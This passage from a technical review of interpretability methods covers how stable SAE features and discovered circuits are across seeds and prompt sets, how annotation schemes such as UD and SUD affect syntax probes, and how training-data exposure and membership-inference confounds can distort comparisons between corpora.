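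Each cell has only one pair of seeds, so small differences in these results mean little, such as the one on Pythia 1.4B between 71.5% for the model's own text and 71.4% for one set of instructions. A more basic objection is that a model's own writing is still a corpus, with its own topics and styles. An SAE trained on it may describe well what the model does when it writes freely, but a researcher who wants to know how the model reads Victorian letters will have to run the model on Victorian letters.

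The two Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries shared only about a tenth of their features after 150 million tokens of training. Longer training generally increases agreement between seeds, but a corpus of old text limited to one decade and one style may be too small for longer training. The Brown family corpora, with about a million words each, are useful for testing an SAE but much too small to train one.

### How a circuit search works

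A circuit search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two components if one takes the other's output as input. Researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version, for example by changing a name so that the right answer is different. They then run the model on the original prompt, but replace the value passing along one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the output a lot, the edge matters.

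Because testing every edge like this is slow, many methods estimate the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes. They average the estimates over all prompts and keep the edges with the highest scores. Another method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

A good circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour when everything outside it receives corrupted input. The usual measure of this is faithfulness:

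$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with all edges corrupted. If the full model scores 4, the corrupted model −4 and the circuit 2.4, the faithfulness is 6.4/8 = 0.8.

Researchers usually compare two circuits by the intersection over union (IoU) of their edges, the same ratio used for neuron explanations. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, their IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43, so circuits with an IoU below 0.5 can still share most of their edges.

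### Circuits for 32 variants of four tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, from May 2026, tested whether circuits survive small changes to a task. It used four tasks: choosing the right name to end a sentence, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. The researchers wrote 32 variants, which differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to search for a circuit in up to three models, then tested that circuit on the prompts of related variants.

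A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the new variant's own circuit by more than a margin for noise.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the pairs transferred in both directions. Three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so this figure is weak evidence about tasks in general. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, for the first object in the list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

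The margin for noise comes from resampling the test prompts. It does not include the variation between searches on different prompts of the same variant, which is equivalent to the variation between SAEs trained with different seeds. Some of the 86 one-way results might disappear if the margin included this variation.

Edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

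As a remedy, the paper proposes grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, and then searching for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs with no transfer, this mostly put the two variants into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also worked on clearly different variants, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting.

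### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, based on how often they occur in the Pile, the models' training corpus.

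The team used four bands of 703 words each, matched for length, and a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of the five conditions, they drew three new sets of prompts and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The repeated draws provide the baseline that the May experiment lacked.

| Model | Edge overlap within a condition | Edge overlap between conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
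| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

Word frequency has a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC selects. For the largest model, the edges selected for rare and common words had an overlap of 0.366, but two searches within the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

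The team then tested whether even this small difference affects the computation. They added the edges specific to one band to the edges common to all five conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between those common edges alone and the full circuits.

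Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the activations at the last token of a prompt from one band and inserted them into a prompt from another. In the same four models, the output followed the inserted activations in at least 94% of cases. They conclude that the circuits look specialised but carry out the same computation, and call this "phantom specialization".

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, they confirmed beforehand that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results like those for copying, with different edges but broad transfer.

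The May and June results are compatible, since copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first. The two teams also judged transfer differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency bands were 92% accurate on the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands were only 72% accurate on the lower ones. Under the May criterion, that might well have counted as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the low-frequency circuits had more edges.

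The method used to test circuits can also hide differences between them. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search did not select. This raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Keeping so much of the model intact could make almost any two circuits appear interchangeable.

This is mildly reassuring for old text, because archaic words are rare in modern training data and rarity alone does not seem to require a separate copying mechanism. But the experiment used only single-token words, while many old spellings split into several tokens. It also tested circuits made of connections between whole components, which could look the same even if the features inside those components differed.

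### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared three ways of changing the prompts: resampling the original dataset with replacement, generating new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. Each time, they repeated the circuit search and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped.

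The overall averages were 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average excludes subject–verb agreement because the team did not paraphrase that task's very simple prompts. The next table covers only the model and task combinations that have all three results. In one task the model has to choose a name, and in the other it has to complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt.

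| Task and model | Resampled | New dataset | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Name, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Name, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Name, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Paraphrasing and new datasets had similar effects on average, and neither was consistently worse. The low figures for resampling are surprising, because a new dataset replaces all the prompts and should change the circuit at least as much as resampling, which reuses some of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. Part of the reason may be that a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which makes it effectively smaller.

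For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to explain the higher rate. The original dataset may also have differed from the generated ones, in which case the first column isn't directly comparable with the other two.

Many of these circuits are also very small. The circuits for the name task in the Llama-Instruct model had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 6/8 = 0.75. The subject–verb circuit in GPT-2 had an overlap of 1.00 under resampling, but it consisted of a single edge.

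The instability comes from a real difference between prompts. When the team calculated the effects in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a common gradient approximation, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average effect over 100 prompts is uncertain by about 5%, which is enough to reorder edges with similar scores. Those near the cut-off then drop in and out of the circuit.

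The search settings can matter even more than the prompts. On the later-year task, changing how the method combined and corrupted the data reduced the overlap with the most typical circuit to as little as 0.086. A comparison of corpora should therefore keep the settings fixed, and ideally be repeated with a second set of settings.

The team recommends at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggests a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. In their resampling experiment, only one of eight combinations of model and task reached 0.8, and its circuit had only one edge.

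### What certified stability guarantees

Resampling shows how much a circuit varied across the datasets a researcher tested. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that also covers untested datasets, as long as they are close to the original.

Their method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this many times. If the share of searches that include an edge is above a threshold $\tau$, the method certifies the edge as part of the circuit. If the share that leave it out is above $\tau$, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise it abstains. The same procedure works with neurons in place of edges.

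With high statistical confidence, a certified decision then stays the same for every dataset within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, the result before rounding is 5.67, so the guarantee covers any five edits. Each search then uses only about a tenth of the examples. With $p=0.5$, the result before rounding is below 1, so the guarantee covers no edits.

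The guarantee falls far short of covering the replacement of a whole corpus. To cover 1,000 edits at the same threshold, $p$ would have to be about 0.9994. With a dataset of 1,000 prompts, each search would then have less than one prompt on average. The guarantee also concerns stability rather than correctness, so an edge that the search includes because of a quirk shared by nearly all the prompts will pass easily.

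Certified circuits seem to generalise better in practice. In image models, they were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits on unusual or distorted pictures. In GPT-2, they needed up to 80% fewer edges for the same or better accuracy on three prompt-based tasks. The improvement on unusual pictures is the closest of these results to a change of corpus, but it is experimental and the guarantee does not cover it.

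### From short prompts to natural corpora

The language experiments on circuits described here use prompts made of sums, lists of boxes, strings of random words or templated sentences, and none compares natural corpora. They show how sensitive a circuit search is to vocabulary, wording and the choice of examples, which is only indirect evidence about period and style. The SAE experiments use natural text, but they compare web pages with chats and instructions, and none isolates the effect of when the text was written.

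Circuit researchers use templates because they need a clear right answer and a corrupted prompt that differs as little as possible from the original, and ordinary prose seldom provides either.

Subject–verb agreement may be the easiest place to start. Sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are" occur in text of any modern period, the verb is the answer, and changing "keys" to "key" gives the corrupted version. A researcher could collect such sentences from the 1961 and 1990s corpora of the Brown family, split each collection in two, and run the search on all four halves. The overlap and transfer between halves from the same period would be the baseline for judging the difference between periods. Each corpus has only a million words and may not contain enough suitable sentences, so the researcher might have to add other matched texts or accept a less precise comparison.

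## Changing the annotation instead of the text

A probe can score differently on two corpora because people labelled them under different rules. A researcher can isolate this effect by keeping the model and the text fixed and changing only the labels. Syntax suits this test because linguists disagree about how to diagram a sentence's structure, and many studies depend on such diagrams. Graichen and colleagues count 147 studies that use probes to examine syntax in language models.

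### Two trees for one sentence

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the root, to another word called its head. Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme with treebanks in dozens of languages, gives priority to content words, such as nouns and main verbs, as heads. Its variant Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives priority to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs.

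In "The dog chased the cat from the room", both schemes make "chased" the root and attach "dog" and "cat" to it. UD also attaches "room" to "chased", and then "from" to "room". SUD attaches "from" to "chased" and "room" to "from". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

| Pair | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| chased, room | 1 | 2 |
| chased, from | 2 | 1 |
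| dog, room | 2 | 3 |

The SUD tree is also taller. Its longest path down from the root has three links (chased, from, room, the), while UD's has two.

UD's choice makes languages easier to compare. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) gives the Finnish version of this sentence, in which the single word *huoneesta* means "from the room". UD links the verb directly to the noun in both languages, whereas SUD links them through *from* in English.

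### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in the distances between activations. Activations encode much besides syntax, so the structural probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$. The distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\|B(h_i-h_j)\|_2^2$$

Training adjusts a single $B$ so that these squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances for every pair of words in each sentence of a treebank.

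Squaring the distance lets a tree fit exactly. Suppose $B$ places "chased" at (0, 0), "room" at (1, 0) and "from" at (1, 1). The squared distances are 1 between "chased" and "room", 1 between "room" and "from", and 2 between "chased" and "from", as in the UD tree. Swapping the positions of "room" and "from" gives the SUD tree. The activations are the same under both schemes, so the comparison tests which arrangement a $B$ can produce more accurately over thousands of sentences.

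Researchers turn the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the smallest possible total distance. They then calculate the share of links that match the treebank. A second probe can estimate each word's depth below the root, which identifies the head in each linked pair.

The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* cautions that a probe shows only what it can extract. This limit matters when two annotation schemes produce trees of different shapes.

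### UD and SUD in 13 languages

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes for both schemes on the same treebanks in 13 languages. They probed multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language.

On average, the UD probe was 3 percentage points more accurate than the SUD probe at finding a word's head in BERT's layer 7, and 4 points more accurate with a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, its advantage reached 10 points or more in the best layers. In Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the SUD probe was more accurate in some layers, mostly the first four and the last two.

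The gap hardly changed when the team cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, so treebank size does not explain it. SUD trees are not harder to learn in general either. Parsers fine-tuned from BERT found the right head for 89.9% of words under UD and 89.6% under SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Tree shape is a better explanation. The average tree height is 4.20 links in UD and 5.91 in SUD. The increase is large in Japanese, which has many function words (4.40 to 8.18), and small in Turkish, which relies on suffixes (3.01 to 3.37). Across the 13 languages, the increase in height had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage, so the increase accounts for about two thirds of the variation in that advantage.

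### A property of the model or of the probe?

Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the syntactic information in both models fits UD better for most languages. But the SUD treebanks were converted automatically from the UD ones, and most of an SUD tree can be worked out from the UD tree and the parts of speech. The difference in fit may therefore reflect which tree shapes suit the probe more than which analysis the model uses. In 2021, Kulmizev and Nivre called the study "a cautionary tale" and attributed its results to a mixture of tree shape, the probe, the languages' morphology and how treebanks split text into words.

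Later work supports the suspicion about the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes were less accurate when linked words were further apart in the sentence or deeper in the tree. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a depth of ten links, the probe did about as well as raw distances between activations, which require no training. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

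SUD's taller trees have more deep links, so the bias against deep links should by itself lower SUD's scores. The bias towards nearby words should slightly help SUD, because its links span 3.00 words on average, compared with 3.14 in UD. Depth apparently matters more than distance, although Diego-Simón and colleagues tested only UD trees.

Word meaning could also favour UD. *Derivational Probing* (2025) warns that cues from meaning may influence structural probes. In UD, 32% of links connect nouns and verbs with each other, compared with 22% in SUD. A probe that partly measures whether two words go together in meaning would therefore gain more under UD. Researchers could check this by refitting both probes on sentences with invented nouns and verbs.

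### Three ways to label who did what

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three schemes for semantic roles, which describe how each participant is involved in an event. They used English sentences labelled under all three schemes and a smaller German corpus labelled the same way. The table shows how each scheme would label "Mary" in "Mary bought a book", along with the accuracy of probes on multilingual BERT.

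| Scheme | Label for "Mary" | Labels in the English data | English accuracy | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | Agent | 23 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | Buyer | 189 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

The English scores are close, but the probes used different layers. Each probe took separate inputs for the verb and the participant, both weighted averages over all layers, with the weights learned in training. For the participant, the weights under every scheme mostly favoured the layers that a probe for grammatical relations also used. For the verb, the English PropBank probe used those same layers, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, which were also the most useful for identifying the word itself.

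Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the schemes work. VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning and assign roles by group, so a probe needs information about which verb is present. PropBank's numbered roles are closer to syntax. A researcher with only PropBank labels might have reported that BERT's information about semantic roles is in the same layers as its syntactic information, while one with FrameNet labels would have placed part of it in lower layers.

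The German PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. The German labels came from a FrameNet corpus through partly automatic conversion, which kept the numbering consistent within each FrameNet group. The probe may have learned those groups even though the labels had PropBank's format. This is plausible, but the English and German corpora also differ in language, text and size. The comparison within English is stronger evidence because it uses the same sentences.

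### Distinctions that the labels leave out

Activations can also contain syntactic distinctions that a scheme does not make. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models and applied them to questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

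In UD, "him" or "he" is one link from its verb in all three. But the probe's distance was longer for "him to eat" than for the "see" question, and shorter for "he ate", in every model and at most layers. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of 2 to 3.

Chen and Chin explain the pattern with a theory of clause structure from generative grammar, which they treat as one possible account. The pronouns may also contribute. "He" is nearly always a subject and "him" usually an object, so a probe trained on ordinary text could learn to put "he" closer to the verb. But when Chen and Chin replaced only the activation of the main verb ("expect" or "think") with one from the other kind of question, the distance shifted as the theory predicts, in both directions, in 10 of the 13 models. The pronouns had not changed, so they cannot explain that shift. As Chen and Chin argue, a score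 against UD trees is therefore only a lower bound on the syntax in the activations.

### Treebank scores and minimal pairs

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with more accurate syntax probes make fewer grammatical mistakes, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on Penn Treebank sentences, using UD trees from an automatic parser, and chose the layers using the treebank's test set. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. They measured each model's grammatical performance by how often it gave the acceptable sentence in a BLiMP pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

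| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural probe restricted to rotating and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Probe for each word's head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The slope of 0.133 means a probe score 10 points higher goes with only 1.3 points more accuracy on the pairs. None of the three slopes is statistically significant.

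Every kind of information may be easier to read from a better model's activations, so even a strong correlation could have been unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts the distance between two words of the same part of speech in a set of static word vectors. Including it in the regression lowered the structural probe's slope to 0.109.

Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and their antecedents had a significant relationship with any syntax probe, and that relationship remained when the control probe was included. But the control probe also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection to it, so a single correlation of this kind is weak evidence.

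With 32 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The structural probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6 if the models are treated as independent. The comparison of individual sentences is stronger evidence against a relationship. For most models, on three of four difficult sets of pairs, whether the probe found the decisive link, such as the one between subject and verb, matched whether the model got the pair right only about 40% to 60% of the time.

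The annotation scheme may matter here too. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb "are" agrees with "keys". UD makes "table" the root and attaches both words to it, so they are two links apart, while in SUD they are one link apart. Agarwal and colleagues used only UD, and repeating the test with SUD trees would show whether the lack of a relationship depends on the scheme. Grammaticality probes avoid this problem because they use no trees. Those that Wang and colleagues trained on BLiMP also recognised artificially corrupted sentences, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

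### One scheme, six languages

The opposite design keeps the annotation scheme and changes the text. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models using UD treebanks in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They probed six of the models in the languages other than English. The probes predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense.

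In the 2025 version of the study, linear probes for inflection were at least 90% accurate at nearly all layers in most languages, and 85% to 92% accurate in Turkish. Lemma accuracy fell with depth in every language, from 95% to 25% in Turkish but only to 60–80% in Russian. Lemma probes did about as well when each word had a random label, so their scores mainly reflect how easily a probe can recognise individual words.

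The contrast between lemma and inflection appeared in all six languages, so it is unlikely to come from the text of one treebank. The differences between languages are harder to interpret because the treebanks differ in size. In the releases that Kulmizev and colleagues used, the Russian treebank had 48,814 sentences and the Turkish one 3,664. Li and Subramani found that probes do better on frequent forms, so the small size of the Turkish treebank could explain some of its low scores.

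Labels can also differ between languages that share a scheme. Turkish nouns have case endings that English nouns lack, so the inflection probes for the two languages have different sets of categories. The study's best control is its use of six small models with the same architecture and amount of training text, each trained on a different language.

### Separating label effects from text effects

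When two corpora have labels from different sources, even a simple count can mislead. Peng and Zeldes counted the dependency links that cross when drawn above a sentence. In finished UD treebanks, these made up 0.79% of links in GUM and 0.46% in the English Web Treebank. GUM's annotators had worked with dependencies from the start, while the other treebank began as phrase structure, which groups words into nested phrases. When Peng and Zeldes applied the same automatic conversion from phrase structure to both corpora, the order reversed, with 0.29% for GUM and 0.34% for the English Web Treebank. The difference therefore depends on how the labels were made, and is not good evidence of a difference between genres. The converted figures are not the true rates either, because the conversion loses crossing links and GUM's phrase structures came from a parser.

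Labelling the same text under two schemes separates the effect of the annotation from the effect of the text. Suppose a probe scores 85% on news under scheme A and 75% on old letters under scheme B. If a new probe scores 78% on the same news relabelled under B, the labels account for 7 of the 10 points and the text for 3. Relabelling the letters under A would show whether the scheme has the same effect on them.

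It takes less work to convert both corpora to one scheme and measure the errors. Peng and Zeldes corrected 8,300 words by hand to check conversions into Universal Dependencies. The converter chose the wrong head for 1.7% of words when it started from Stanford Dependencies, an older but similar scheme. Extra annotation, such as whether a name belongs to a person or an organisation, reduced the error to 0.45%. The error was about 10% when the conversion started from phrase structure.

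Such errors can be large enough to look like a finding. If a probe finds the true head of 80% of words, and conversion errors are random and never match the probe's own mistakes, its measured score is

$$0.80\times(1-0.017)\approx0.79\qquad\text{or}\qquad0.80\times(1-0.10)=0.72$$

The difference of about 7 points is larger than the average gap between UD and SUD in BERT. The errors also vary with style. Without the extra annotation, news and biographies were the hardest genres to convert from Stanford Dependencies, because they contain many names and UD treats "Frank Bank", a person, differently from "World Bank".

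Human annotators make mistakes too. To measure them, two people can independently label a sample from each corpus under the same guidelines. The same pair should label both samples, in mixed order, so that a difference between annotators is not mistaken for a difference between texts.

Even an error-free conversion has limits. Kulmizev and Nivre describe conversion between syntactic theories as usually "heuristic and lossy", and a converter cannot reliably restore a distinction that the original annotators never recorded. In such cases, it is safer to merge categories into broader ones that both corpora can represent, though the comparison then tests a coarser claim.

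## Text the model saw in training

One corpus may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data and another not at all, even if the two match in period, style and annotation.

Old text has had more time to be copied. Anyone can post a book once it is out of copyright, so the same novel may appear on Project Gutenberg, in archives of scanned books and on sites that copy from both. The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, includes the old books in PG-19. Famous research corpora spread because researchers share them. Many treebanks are free to download with their labels, so a model may have been trained on the labels as well as the sentences.

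### Copies, near copies and discussion

A search for long shared runs of words will find exact copies of a text. Near copies, such as scans with errors, modernised editions, paraphrases and translations, are much harder to find. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of Polish print from 1800 to 1918 and notes that a clean transcription and a scan of the same work in old spelling share few word sequences, so a search for duplicates misses them. Discussion of a text, such as a review of a novel, can teach a model who the characters are without making any particular sentence much easier to predict. This could affect a probe for facts about the novel but hardly matter for a study of how the model copies words.

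Text that was never in the training data can still overlap with it a lot. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) examined text that the Pile's creators had held out. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out biomedical articles also occurred in the training data, as did 77% of those in the GitHub files. When the team replaced a single token in passages the model had seen, methods for detecting training text classed the altered passages as unseen more reliably than passages that really were unseen.

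### How exposure can mislead a comparison

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) converts the activations at each layer into a probability for the correct next token. This probability rises sharply in the later layers whether or not the model has memorised the text. For memorised text, it is often more than 0.5 higher in those layers than for unmemorised text, and the correct token becomes highly predictable well before the final layer.

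A finding can appear to hold across periods and styles when it has been tested only on text the model has memorised. Suppose a researcher finds that a model's prediction of the next word has usually stopped changing three quarters of the way through its layers, both in a famous novel from 1850 and in a famous speech from 1960. If the model has memorised both texts, its prediction may stop changing several layers later in last month's newspaper, and the researcher could easily mistake the effect of memorisation for an effect of period.

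Probes can also detect exposure from activations when the test sentences are new. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names in questions and answers about famous people with random strings, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of them in turn. Probes could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probes. After 30 more training passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where chance is 50%.

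Exposure to text in training is a particular concern for truth probes, because a true sentence such as "Paris is in France" has many near copies in any large training corpus, while an invented false sentence has few. A probe could partly detect familiarity and still transfer between datasets in which the true sentences are the familiar ones.

### A leakage study of reading-time corpora

Psycholinguists compare how long people take to read each word with a model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the word. Surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well. Some researchers suspected leakage, because larger models might have memorised the passages and so give their words unnaturally low surprisal. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this suspicion in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*.

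One study searched the Pile and OpenWebText for text from five reading-time corpora, which include 13 passages from the Brown Corpus and 13 chapters of a 1920 Agatha Christie novel. For each passage, it found the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training text. The search used an index that gives, for each token, the length of the longest match ending there. For example, if the training text contains "the cat sat" and also contains "down", but never right after "sat", the lengths for "the cat sat down" are 1, 2, 3 and 1, so the longest overlap is 3.

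Little of the text had leaked into the training data. Only Provo, a corpus of short passages from news, magazines and fiction, had passages that occurred there in full, most of them fewer than ten times. Other overlaps of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice. A well-known corpus may therefore be less exposed than expected, although 13 passages are weak evidence about the other samples in Brown, and the search misses paraphrases.

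Oh and colleagues then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens from the Pile. This training text shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well on all five corpora, so leakage isn't necessary to explain the original result. Fine-tuning the models on the passages made the effect stronger, so leakage could have exaggerated that result.

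The study tested only the models' predictions, but its design would also suit work on their internals. A researcher could measure the overlap between the training and test text, repeat a probe or circuit analysis on a model trained without the test text, and then add that text to the training data to see how the result changes.

Training models for this is expensive. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, one trained on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus with extra passages inserted. Some versions contain paraphrased passages instead, which would help to separate exact copies from near copies. Suppose a probe's accuracy on the inserted passages is 84% in the standard model and 90% in the other, while on unrelated text it is 83% and 85%. The estimated effect of exposure is

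$$(90-84)-(85-83)=4\text{ points}$$

The second bracket removes whatever makes one model easier to probe in general.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *From Representation to Readout* after fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning let a linear probe recover more information about the next token, and the gain was larger for problems in the training set than for other problems. This difference grew with the number of training passes. Training on a text can therefore directly raise a probe's score on that text.

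### Before and after the training cutoff

An easier way to vary exposure is to compare text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. The later text can't have been in the training data, but it also has new topics, names and vocabulary, some of it influenced by chatbots.

The problem of seen and unseen text coming from different periods first arose in research on membership inference, the task of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Several benchmarks used articles or books from before a cutoff as seen text and later ones as unseen. Duan and colleagues tested the detection methods on Pythia models. No method had an AUROC above 0.58 when the seen and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, but the best reached 0.80 when the unseen articles dated from August 2023 onwards. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the same-period unseen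 articles also appeared in the training data, compared with 14% in the later articles.

Two other teams classified texts without using the language model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts alone. It almost perfectly separated the two halves of WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from 2023 on, mainly by using years such as "2014" and "2023". Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, outperformed the best published methods on eight datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their classifier identified 94.7% of the seen texts in WikiMIA, compared with 43.2% for the best method that used a model.

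A shorter time gap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that research papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term tied to a conference deadline that month.

Matching the period of writing may not make seen and unseen texts comparable either. Meeus and colleagues compared Project Gutenberg books uploaded before and after a model's release, all dating from 1850 to 1910. Word counts still separated the two groups, even without the first and last tenth of each book, where the site's standard notices appear. The later uploads had less old formatting and fewer racial slurs. A researcher who samples old novels by upload date could easily mistake such differences for an effect of exposure.

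Dai and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a text had been in a model's training data. On Wikipedia text split by date, the probe on the best layer of Qwen2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.78. On two datasets whose unseen texts came from the same mixture as the seen ones, probes on another model, Tulu 3, reached only 0.55 and 0.61. The Qwen2-7B probe scored well above a text-only classifier, but that doesn't prove it detected exposure. It may have used information about dates, which activations contain a good deal of, as the headline probes showed, and which a simple text classifier may partly miss.

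### Fairer comparisons of seen and unseen text

The most convincing remedy uses the random order of training data. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models saved most of the way through their first pass over the data, and compared text the models had already seen with text they had not yet reached. Shuffling had spread topics and periods evenly across the two sets. None of the six methods for detecting training text did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

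Interpretability researchers could run a probe or an SAE on the same two samples, and any reliable difference would come from exposure. This would test the effect of roughly one exposure, but a famous speech may occur hundreds of times in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that training text gets easier to detect with more passes over the data, so a null result here would not rule out an effect for famous texts.

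In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. They also dropped unseen texts that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training corpus. On the remaining texts, the best methods for detecting seen texts had an average AUROC of 0.68. Collections of mathematics problems were the easiest to detect.

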